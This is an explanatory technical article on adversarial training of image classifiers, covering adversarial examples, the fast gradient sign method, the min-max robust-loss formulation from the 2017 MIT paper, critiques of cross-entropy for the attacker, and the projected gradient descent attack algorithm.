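# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent as a min-max problem

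## Adversarial examples and the 2017 MIT proposal

Adversarial training with projected gradient descent is a way of training image classifiers so that small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture do not change its label. Five MIT researchers proposed it in June 2017 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Before each adjustment of the classifier, their procedure searches for the small change to each training picture that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the changed picture instead of the original. Earlier methods also trained on altered pictures, but the paper introduced a stronger search and claimed that a network that withstands this search will also withstand every other attack of the same broad kind.

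### Classifiers, loss and gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to probabilities, one probability for each class. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels enters as a list x of 784 numbers; a colour image has three numbers per pixel. In a neural network the list passes through a series of layers, and each layer typically multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The numbers in the matrices, together with the constants, are the network's weights, written θ. The last layer produces one score per class, the logits z₁ to zₖ, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

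$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the classifier's label for the image.

Training requires a measure of how wrong the output is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$$

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6.

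The loss depends on the weights and the image, and one can take its gradient with respect to either. The gradient with respect to the weights, ∇θL, has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises when that weight increases slightly and everything else stays fixed. Training takes many small steps against this gradient, θ ← θ − η∇θL, where η is the step size. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel, which gives the direction to change that pixel to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, computes both. In lecture notes from the following year, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe an attack in these terms, with the attacker holding θ fixed and optimising over the image.

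### Small changes that flip the label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network output l for x + r, while keeping all pixels in the valid range from 0 to 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser that minimised the size of the change plus the loss for the wrong label. This worked for every network and image they studied, and the changed images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. One figure shows quite different photographs that the network all labelled "ostrich" after imperceptible changes.

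A comparison in the same paper suggests that the networks were not merely bad at handling noise, and that the direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero.

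Szegedy and his co-authors also found that adversarial examples transfer. Images built to fool one network often fooled another with a different design or one trained on different data. Across the pairs of digit classifiers they tried, examples made for one network caused error rates of 2% to 87% on another.

Transfer matters because an attacker may not have full access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access, including the model's design and weights, and can compute ∇ₓL directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or works on a substitute. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, assume white-box access throughout. They call this assumption both conservative and realistic, since an attacker without access can train a substitute model, attack it, and transfer the results to the original.

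An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within stated limits, so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers are still studying why such inputs exist; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent example. The definition leaves open what counts as a slight change, and almost everything that follows depends on that choice.

### How large a change counts as small

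Write δ for the list of changes to the pixels. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance, which accumulates over pixels. The two norms can therefore rank the same two changes in opposite order. For example, in a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, while flipping one pixel from black to white gives 1 for both norms. Some papers also use ℓ0, which counts the changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner note that none of these norms is a perfect measure of how similar two images look to people.

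The MIT group worked mainly with the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε, so an attacker restricted to it can change each pixel by up to ε, independently of the others.

The meaning of a given ε depends on the images. Two datasets recur throughout this literature, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes both. MNIST consists of 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. MNIST is easier to classify. A standard network reached 99.4% accuracy on it, while the best methods of the time reached about 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner warn that the two datasets seem to behave differently under attack, and that researchers should not judge a defence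 on MNIST alone.

The MIT group set ε = 0.3 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255. On a 0-to-1 scale, the CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or about 0.03, so the attacker can change each MNIST pixel by nearly ten times as much.

A budget of 0.3 would be large for a photograph, but it is less severe for MNIST because nearly all the pixels are either ink or no ink. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point this out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and note that people can read the digits without difficulty after changes of 0.25. With a budget of 0.3, a black pixel can rise to at most 0.3 and a white one can fall to no less than 0.7, so the two remain distinct. Beyond 0.5, as Mądry and colleagues observe, the attacker can turn the whole image a uniform grey, and no classifier could recover the digit.

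### The fast gradient sign method

The optimiser in the 2013 experiments was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The formula follows from approximating the loss as a linear function of the pixels near x. Under this approximation, a change δ raises the loss by the sum of δᵢ times the i-th entry of the gradient. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its gradient entry. So every pixel moves up or down by ε, and the attacker has to compute the gradient only once.

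Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that so crude a step can do harm because networks behave in a largely linear way and images have many pixels. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m, then moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the increase is 196m, though no pixel moves by more than a quarter of its range. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel.

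On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%. The paper's best-known picture shows a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labels correctly until FGSM shifts its pixels by the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. The label then changes from "panda" with 58% confidence to "gibbon" with 99%, according to Patterson's lecture slides, *Adversarial Examples*.

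The same paper also used FGSM for defence, training a network on an equal mixture of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM versions of them. The FGSM images were regenerated continually as the weights changed. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified at least 86% of FGSM examples. The result was encouraging, but the test used the same attack as the training.

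### Defences that did not last

By early 2017 there were many other defences. Typically, someone proposed a method and showed that it stopped the known attacks, and then a slightly different attack succeeded. Defensive distillation is the clearest case. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network with its logits divided by a constant T before the softmax. They used its output probabilities as labels to train a second network in the same way, then ran the second network without the division. The success rate of the attack they tested fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They reported that the procedure could shrink the gradients that an attacker relies on by a factor of 10³⁰.

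In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method also stopped FGSM. That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke it in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They traced the original attack's failure to the size of the logits. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. When the division is removed after training, these logits saturate the softmax, making the output so close to certain that small changes to the image barely affect it. Adversarial examples still existed, but the attack could no longer find them. Carlini and Wagner restored the division when computing the gradient and made two other minor changes. The modified attack got the distilled network to output a wrong label of their choosing for 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 4.7%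 of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. They concede that the comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack to distillation, but the results show little sign of any protection.

In August Carlini and Wagner followed up with new attacks for the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and used them to find adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks. Other researchers had meanwhile given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect and reject them. In May 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these detection schemes and defeated them all.

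The MIT group thought the problem went deeper than bad luck or careless testing, because work on defences gave no good account of what it guaranteed. Even if a defence stops three attacks, a better one might succeed, and we can't rule that out unless someone has said which class of attacks the defence stops. This complaint did not apply to everyone. In separate 2015 papers, Huang and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues had already written down a version of the MIT paper's min-max problem, though they considered only one-step attacks.

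### The MIT paper and its three claims

Aleksander Mądry, Aleksandar Makelov, Ludwig Schmidt, Dimitris Tsipras and Adrian Vladu released the paper as a preprint in June 2017 and presented it in 2018 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The preprint's abstract describes a guarantee that would protect against "any adversary". The ICLR version (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018), which has the same title, replaces that phrase in the abstract with "a well-defined class of adversaries".

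Before choosing a defence, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" specifies which changes an attacker may make to an image, for instance any change within the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. The min-max problem is then to find weights that minimise the maximum loss the attacker can cause within those limits. If that maximum loss is small, no allowed change fools the network, whatever algorithm the attacker uses to look for one.

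Mądry and colleagues make three claims about this problem.

1. It can be solved in practice. There was good reason to doubt this. As a function of the pixels, the loss has many separate peaks, and a method that climbs along the gradient might stop at a low one and miss a much higher one nearby. As a function of the weights the problem is no better behaved. The authors report experiments in which gradient methods nevertheless solve it reliably.

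2. Projected gradient descent is a "universal" first-order adversary. A first-order attack is one that uses only the model's loss and the gradient of that loss with respect to the input; FGSM is an example. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind where FGSM takes one large one, and returns to the permitted set after each step. The authors conjecture that no first-order attack will find significantly worst-case inputs beyond those PGD finds, so that a network trained to resist PGD resists all of them.

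3. Capacity matters. Capacity means how complicated a function a network can represent, in practice its width, depth or number of parameters. According to the paper, a network needs significantly more of it to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images correctly, because the boundary between two classes has to keep clear of a whole region around each image and not just of the image itself.

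Based on these claims, the group trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with much better results on MNIST. They wrote that their findings "suggest that secure neural networks are within reach", and they publicly challenged other researchers to attack both networks.

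## Stating the goal as a min-max problem

All three claims concern one formula, which differs from the formula for ordinary training by a single operation. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution of images and their labels, (x, y) is one image with its correct label, and 𝔼 is the average over 𝒟. Nobody has access to 𝒟, so in practice one minimises the average loss over a training set and hopes that the result carries over to new images. This average includes the loss only at the training images, so a network can have a loss near zero on every one of them and an enormous loss at points a barely visible distance away.

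Mądry and colleagues therefore let an attacker change each image first:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The perturbation set S contains every change the attacker may make, and δ is the change the attacker picks. The robust loss ρ(θ) is the highest loss the attacker can cause on each example, averaged over the data. The defender controls only θ, while the attacker controls δ but not the label y or the choice of images.

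Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker picks a separate δ for each image, while the defender must use one θ for all of them. The attacker is white-box, meaning it picks δ after seeing the weights, and it has unlimited ability to search S. The label y stays the same when x becomes x + δ, which assumes that no change in S turns a picture of a 3 into an 8. The formula does not guarantee that a given S meets this condition. For now, S is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε.

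The formula combines an inner and an outer problem. The inner problem is to find, for fixed weights, the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to find the weights that minimize the robust loss. Much of the earlier work fits this scheme. Every attack is a method for solving the inner problem, however well or badly, and FGSM is a one-step attempt. When Goodfellow and his co-authors trained on FGSM images, they were working on the outer problem with a linear approximation in place of the true maximum.

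### Where the formula came from

Judging a decision by its worst case is much older than neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trace their formula to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in papers of 1939 and 1945 studied how to choose a decision rule without knowing the true state of the world. One of his answers was to choose the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Robust optimisation later applied the same idea to planning and engineering problems in which some of the numbers are uncertain. The planner specifies a set of values those numbers might take and looks for a plan that works for all of them. The perturbation set S corresponds to this set. The standard book on robust optimisation is Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski's *Robust Optimization* (2009).

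Two groups brought this to neural networks in November 2015. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) minimised the sum, over training images, of the maximum loss within a fixed radius of each image. This is the MIT formula with a finite training set in place of 𝒟. They noted that Goodfellow's group had already discussed a min-max problem of this kind, mainly for its side effects in logistic regression. To solve the inner problem, Huang and colleagues replaced the network around each image with a linear approximation, for which the best change has a closed form. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this closed form is the same as FGSM. They also proposed a variant in which the attacker perturbs the output of an intermediate layer instead of the pixels. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban presented a similar min-max problem explicitly as robust optimisation.

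The MIT group did not invent the formula or claim to. By their account, they differ from both 2015 papers in how they treat the inner problem. The earlier authors thought it could be hard to solve and settled for one linear step. The MIT group examined the loss around each image in detail, concluded that many small steps solve the problem well enough, and trained against an attacker who takes them. They also tested more widely. Shaham's group had tested only against FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That budget is enough to turn every image a uniform grey, so the reported accuracy reflects the weakness of FGSM.

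### A linear classifier, where the inner problem has an exact answer

For a linear classifier with two classes, no search is necessary. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier output the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the pixels. (A constant term changes nothing below.) The margin m = y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and the cross-entropy loss becomes a decreasing function of it:

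$$L = \log\big(1+e^{-m}\big)$$

To raise the loss, the attacker has to lower the margin. A change δ alters the margin by y(w·δ). As in the derivation of FGSM, the worst change moves every pixel by the full ε, here against the sign of y times its weight, so each pixel contributes −ε|wᵢ|. Adding up the contributions gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)\big) = m - \varepsilon\|w\|_1, \qquad \|w\|_1=\sum_i |w_i|$$

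The ℓ1 norm of the weights thus sets the price of each unit of ε.

For a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1) and a two-pixel input x = (0.6, 0.2) labeled +1, the margin is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 and the ℓ1 norm of the weights is 3. The logistic loss is 0.31. With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the first pixel to 0.5 and raises the second to 0.3. The margin falls to 0.7 and the loss rises to 0.40, but the classifier is still right. With ε = 0.4, the worst input is (0.2, 0.6), where the margin is −0.2, the loss is 0.80, and the classifier is wrong. The prediction flips once ε exceeds 1/3, the original margin divided by the ℓ1 norm. Doubling all the weights would double both the margin and the norm and leave this threshold unchanged, so a classifier can't become more robust just by becoming more confident.

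The answer depends on the shape of S. If the attacker may move x by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the margin falls by ε times the Euclidean norm of w, here √5 or about 2.24. At ε = 0.4 the margin is still 0.11, so the attack fails.

For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ constraint, FGSM finds the exact maximum of the loss because the sign of the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image, so one step along its sign may miss the maximum, and an attacker has to search iteratively.

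### The robust loss as a form of regularisation

Once the exact answer replaces the inner maximum, the attacker disappears from the linear problem:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big)\Big]$$

The remaining problem is ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. Statisticians have long used such penalties, called regularisation, typically adding a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep a model simple. The penalty can favour one classifier over another when both have the same clean loss. In the example above, the weights (5/3, 0) also give the input a margin of 1.0, so its clean loss is the same. But their ℓ1 norm is only 5/3, so at ε = 0.4 the margin falls to 0.33 instead of −0.2. Minimising the robust loss at this input therefore favours the weights that are zero on the second pixel.

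The ℓ1 norm here sits inside the logarithm, so its effect on the loss depends on how well the classifier already does on each input. With ‖w‖₁ = 3 and ε = 0.1, it adds 0.09 to the loss on an input with margin 1.0 and about 0.00002 on an input with margin 10. The textbook penalty sits outside the loss and would add the same amount for both.

For a network, the same calculation holds approximately when ε is small. The worst-case loss is then close to L + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, the clean loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Training therefore penalises steep slopes in the loss around the data. The approximation fails at larger ε.

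Mathematicians have since found an exact version for a different idealised case. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, build on an earlier theorem about two-class problems in which the classifier may be any measurable function and the loss simply counts errors. The theorem turns adversarial training into ordinary training plus ε times a penalty, the adversarial total variation. For a classifier that outputs hard labels, the idea is easy to check. An input is open to attack if the classifier already gets it wrong, or if the classifier gets it right but the other label occurs within distance ε. Therefore

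robust error = clean error + share of inputs on the correct side but within ε of the other side.

The last term, the penalty, grows with the length of the boundary between the classes, and most where the boundary runs through dense data. In the limit of small ε it becomes a version of total variation, a measure of boundary length also used to remove noise from images. Image denoising has algorithms with convergence proofs, which rely on writing the total variation as a maximum over a set of test functions. Bungert and Schmitt derive such a formula for the adversarial version and describe it as a first step towards treating the training problem rigorously. None of this applies directly to a network with a fixed number of weights, but it does explain why robustness trades off against accuracy on clean images even in principle. A boundary that winds closely around the data to classify every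 clean image correctly is long, which increases the robust loss.

### What a small robust loss guarantees

If the maximum cross-entropy loss at an image over all changes in S is below ln 2 (about 0.69), no allowed change causes an error. The probability of the correct class then stays above one half under all of them, so no other class can have a higher probability.

Every image that an attacker can get misclassified has a worst-case loss of at least ln 2. Since ρ(θ) is the average worst-case loss over the dataset, the share of such images is at most ρ(θ)/ln 2. A robust loss of 0.07, for example, would limit it to about 10%. The share approaches zero as ρ(θ) does, which is the sense in which Mądry and colleagues say that a network with almost no robust loss is perfectly robust to the attacks in S.

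The guarantee requires the true maximum, and outside simple cases nobody can compute it. What an attack finds is one particular δ, and the loss there is a lower bound on the maximum:

$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta_{\text{found}},\,y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

An attack that causes an error proves that the classifier can be fooled, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust. In the linear example with ε = 0.4, suppose an attacker changes only the first pixel. The margin falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and the loss is 0.60, which is below ln 2, so the classifier still gives the right label. However, changing both pixels produces an error.

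The gap matters during training as well as testing. Training against an attack minimises the lower bound, which can fall either because the network becomes robust or because it changes so that the attack no longer finds the bad inputs. Defensive distillation did the latter by accident. This is called gradient masking, where a model's gradients become useless to an attacker but the adversarial examples remain. One can't tell the two cases apart from the training loss. Proving robustness requires an upper bound on the maximum, which certified training uses.

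The case for the MIT method therefore depends on the empirical claim that PGD's lower bound is close enough to the true maximum to be used in its place.

### Why "saddle point" is a loose name

Mądry and colleagues call their formula a saddle point problem. Strictly speaking, a saddle point is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by moving alone. Writing Φ(θ, δ) for the loss, the pair (θ\*, δ\*) is a saddle point if

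$$\Phi(\theta^*,\delta)\;\le\;\Phi(\theta^*,\delta^*)\;\le\;\Phi(\theta,\delta^*)\quad\text{for all }\theta\text{ and all allowed }\delta$$

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. It is a stronger condition than solving the min-max problem, which only requires finding the θ with the smallest worst-case loss.

A toy game from Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, shows the difference. The defender picks any number x, the attacker picks δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is xδ. For a given x, the attacker can raise the loss to |x|, so the min-max solution is x = 0. At x = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so δ = 1 is a best reply. But if the attacker stays at δ = 1, the loss is x, and the defender can lower it by choosing a negative x. The pair (0, 1) therefore solves the min-max problem but is not a saddle point.

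This game has a saddle point at (0, 0), but other games have none. Suppose both players choose a number between −1 and 1 and the loss is (x − δ)². The defender's safest choice is x = 0, with a worst-case loss of 1. But against any fixed δ, the defender would move to x = δ to reduce the loss to 0, and the attacker would then move away again. The order of play therefore matters, since the loss is 1 if the defender commits first and 0 if the attacker does.

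In adversarial training the defender chooses the weights before the attacker chooses a perturbation, so min-max is the right order even where no equilibrium exists. Adversarial images made once, for one set of weights, are therefore a poor substitute for the inner maximum. The network can learn to handle those images while new ones appear elsewhere in S, so training has to recompute the attacks as the weights change.

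The min-max problem has a saddle point under stronger assumptions. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) study a model in which the defender may choose any measurable function from images to class probabilities, and the loss is one minus the probability of the correct class. The attacker chooses a distribution of altered images, subject to a cost for moving each one. Kim and Kwon prove that, under mild conditions on that cost, a robust classifier and an optimal attack exist and form a saddle point, and that solutions computed from samples converge to the true ones as the sample size grows. They say they use this simplified model because the problem for actual networks is non-convex and hard to analyse.

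### The objection that attackers should not maximise cross-entropy

So far the loss L has been cross-entropy for both players, but people usually care about the number of errors. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) argues that cross-entropy is the right substitute for errors in the outer problem but not in the inner problem.

Some substitute is necessary because an error count jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient. For the defender, cross-entropy works well. Divided by ln 2 it is never smaller than the error count, so pushing it down pushes down a ceiling on the errors. The attacker wants to push the errors up, and raising a ceiling doesn't raise what is underneath it. Suppose that there are three classes, that the first is correct, and that the attacker can reach two points in S:

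| Point | Probabilities of the three classes | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.92 | correct |
| B | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.80 | wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A and reports that the attack failed. The adversarial example was at B.

The problem arises because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas an error also depends on the strongest rival. A loss below ln 2 guarantees that the predicted label is correct. With K classes, a loss above ln K means that the correct class has a probability below 1/K, so some other class must have a higher probability and the predicted label is wrong. Between ln 2 and ln K, the label could be right or wrong. With two classes this range is empty, so the objection doesn't apply to the two-class linear example above. With ten classes the range runs from 0.69 to 2.30.

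Robey and colleagues also show that better optimisation does not solve the problem. They construct a linear classifier that takes two numbers, (x₁, x₂), and gives three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. The cross-entropy reaches its exact maximum, about 0.97, at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still correct. Moving the input the same distance diagonally, to about (0.57, −0.43), gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly picks the third class, even though the cross-entropy is lower, at about 0.92.

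Their remedy is to give the attacker a different objective. The attacker now looks for the change and the wrong class j that together maximise the gap between the logits zⱼ and z_y, and the defender minimises cross-entropy at the resulting input:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)\big], \qquad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\;\max_{j\ne y}\;\big(z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big)$$

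If the largest gap is positive, x + δ\* is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, S contains none. The gap has a usable gradient, and maximising it exactly is equivalent to maximising errors. The game is no longer zero-sum, because one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. In practice the attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the best result, a procedure that Robey and colleagues call BETA, for "best targeted attack". In 2015, Huang's group had proposed a similar attack aimed directly at misclassification. They found it slightly stronger than one based on the loss, but left it out of their training runs because it took K times as much computation.

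BETA's reported gain in robust accuracy over PGD training depends on when the networks are compared. Robey and colleagues trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and ten-step BETA, using ε = 8/255. At the best point of each run, chosen on a validation set, robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack was 45.9% for PGD and 45.2% for BETA, with clean accuracies of 83.7% and 85.4%. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 39.5% for PGD and 45.0% for BETA. The robust accuracy of PGD-trained networks often falls late in training, and the BETA run avoided this. Robey and colleagues attribute the fall to the use of cross-entropy in the inner problem. One comparison on one dataset is weak evidence for that explanation, since stopping PGD training early recovers about the same robustness.

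They also tested BETA purely as an attack, on nine leading CIFAR-10 models. Its results were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard test made up of four fixed attacks, and it ran about five times faster. But one of those four attacks already used the idea of aiming at particular wrong classes, though for testing rather than training, and it did at least as well as BETA on all nine models with the same number of steps.

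There is a good case for keeping cross-entropy. If even its highest value in S is below ln 2, there is no error anywhere in S, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they write that its use in adversarial training "voids all guarantees" on robustness. Their criticism applies where the robust loss stays well above zero, as it does on CIFAR-10, where the MIT network misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. For an image in the undecided range, the training step may well use a harmless point while an error lies next to it.

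The measured effect of this is small. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD with a loss from Carlini and Wagner that, much like BETA, compares the correct class with the highest-scoring incorrect class. It was no more effective than cross-entropy. Their MNIST network kept 94.0% accuracy against it and 93.2% against ordinary PGD with the same number of steps. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 46.8% and 45.8%, although the Carlini-Wagner version ran for 30 steps and ordinary PGD for 20. In experiments by Robey and colleagues, ten steps of BETA reduced their PGD-trained network's accuracy to 43.6%, compared with 45.9% for 40 steps of PGD. So cross-entropy misses roughly two errors per hundred images. To catch them during training, BETA has to run nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and would have to run 999 on a dataset with a thousand classes.

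## Finding the worst-case input with projected gradient descent

Finding the worst δ exactly is possible for a linear classifier but infeasible for large networks. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) points out that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case without the running time exploding as the cases grow. PGD finds an approximate answer by changing δ in small steps to increase the loss. In *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, a talk on the MIT paper, Mądry calls this search, repeated from random starting points, the natural and perhaps the only approach to a loss without special structure.

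### The algorithm

The attacker holds the weights θ fixed and has an image x, its label y, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the ℓ∞ ball the search goes as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball. For each pixel, draw a number uniformly between −ε and ε and add it to the pixel's value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at the current altered image.
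3. Raise each pixel by α if its gradient entry is positive, and lower it by α if the entry is negative.
4. Clip the result. A pixel more than ε away from its original value goes back to the nearer limit, and a pixel below 0 or above 1 goes back to 0 or 1.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps.
6. Run the whole search again from new random points, and keep the result with the highest loss.

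Lines 2 to 4 fit into one formula, where xᵗ is the altered image after t steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. Projection is easy to compute under the ℓ∞ norm because the budget and the valid pixel range give each pixel its own interval, and clipping each pixel to its interval gives the exact projection. For example, with ε = 0.3, a pixel whose original value is 0.05 may take any value from 0 to 0.35.

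The gradient in this formula should be taken at the current point xᵗ, as Mądry and colleagues write it in their lecture notes. The MIT paper prints it as ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), at the original image. Taken literally, that would make every step go in the same direction, and a search from the clean image would end at the same point as FGSM.

Line 6 needs a small change for testing. The tester counts an image as misclassified if any run ends in an error, because the point with the highest cross-entropy may still be classified correctly.

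Most of this procedure predates the MIT paper. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied FGSM repeatedly with a small step, clipping after each one, and called this the basic iterative method. Their method differs from the MIT attack in starting from the clean image, without a random displacement. On a scale from 0 to 255, they moved each pixel by 1 per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. That was enough to reach the edge of the ball while keeping the computation manageable. They compared the method with FGSM on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the iterative method produced more effective adversarial images when ε was below 48.

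The name "projected gradient descent" is imprecise in two ways. The attacker tries to increase the loss, so the method is gradient ascent, or descent on the negative of the loss. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, objects to the name for this reason and adds that practitioners usually take several FGSM steps instead of following the gradient itself, as the textbook method does.

### Why the step uses only the sign of the gradient

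A standard gradient step adds a multiple of the gradient g, so pixels with larger entries in g move further, whereas the signed step moves every pixel by the same amount. Each is the steepest step under a different measure of step length.

Near the current point, a small step s raises the loss by about g·s. If no entry of s may exceed α in size, the best choice is α times the sign of g, by the same argument that produced FGSM, and the loss rises by α‖g‖₁. If instead the Euclidean length of s may not exceed α, the best choice points along the gradient:

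$$s = \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g\cdot s = \alpha\|g\|_2$$

Suppose two pixels have loss gradient g = (0.03, −0.04) and the step size is α = 0.01. The signed step is (0.01, −0.01) and raises the loss by 0.0007. The Euclidean step is (0.006, −0.008) and raises it by 0.0005. The signed step raises the loss more, but its Euclidean length is 0.014, which exceeds the Euclidean step's limit of 0.01.

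The ℓ2 version of PGD uses the Euclidean step and a different projection. If the total change δ is longer than ε, the attacker shrinks it to length ε by multiplying every entry by ε/‖δ‖₂. The valid pixel range complicates this slightly, because a ball and a box do not combine into a separate interval for each entry. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) recommends clipping to the pixel range first and then shrinking. The result satisfies both limits, because shrinking moves the clipped image towards the original, which is also valid. It may not be the nearest point that satisfies both. Most other distance measures have no simple formula for the projection, so ordinary PGD does not apply.

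Mądry and colleagues say that using the sign of the gradient makes the step size easier to choose. A gradient can be tiny at one image and large at another, but a signed step of 0.01 moves a pixel by 0.01 unless its gradient entry is exactly zero. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, ran into this problem when they tried steps along the raw gradient. They searched step sizes from 0.2ε to 2ε for signed steps, but had to search from 1 to 30,000 and beyond for raw gradients.

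They then compared the two kinds of step on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255, tuning the step size for each. After seven steps, the network's accuracy was 43.19% against signed steps and 44.54% against raw ones, so the signed attack was slightly stronger. Signed steps also pushed 86.9% of the pixels to the edge of their interval, while raw steps pushed 59.1% there and left many near their starting values.

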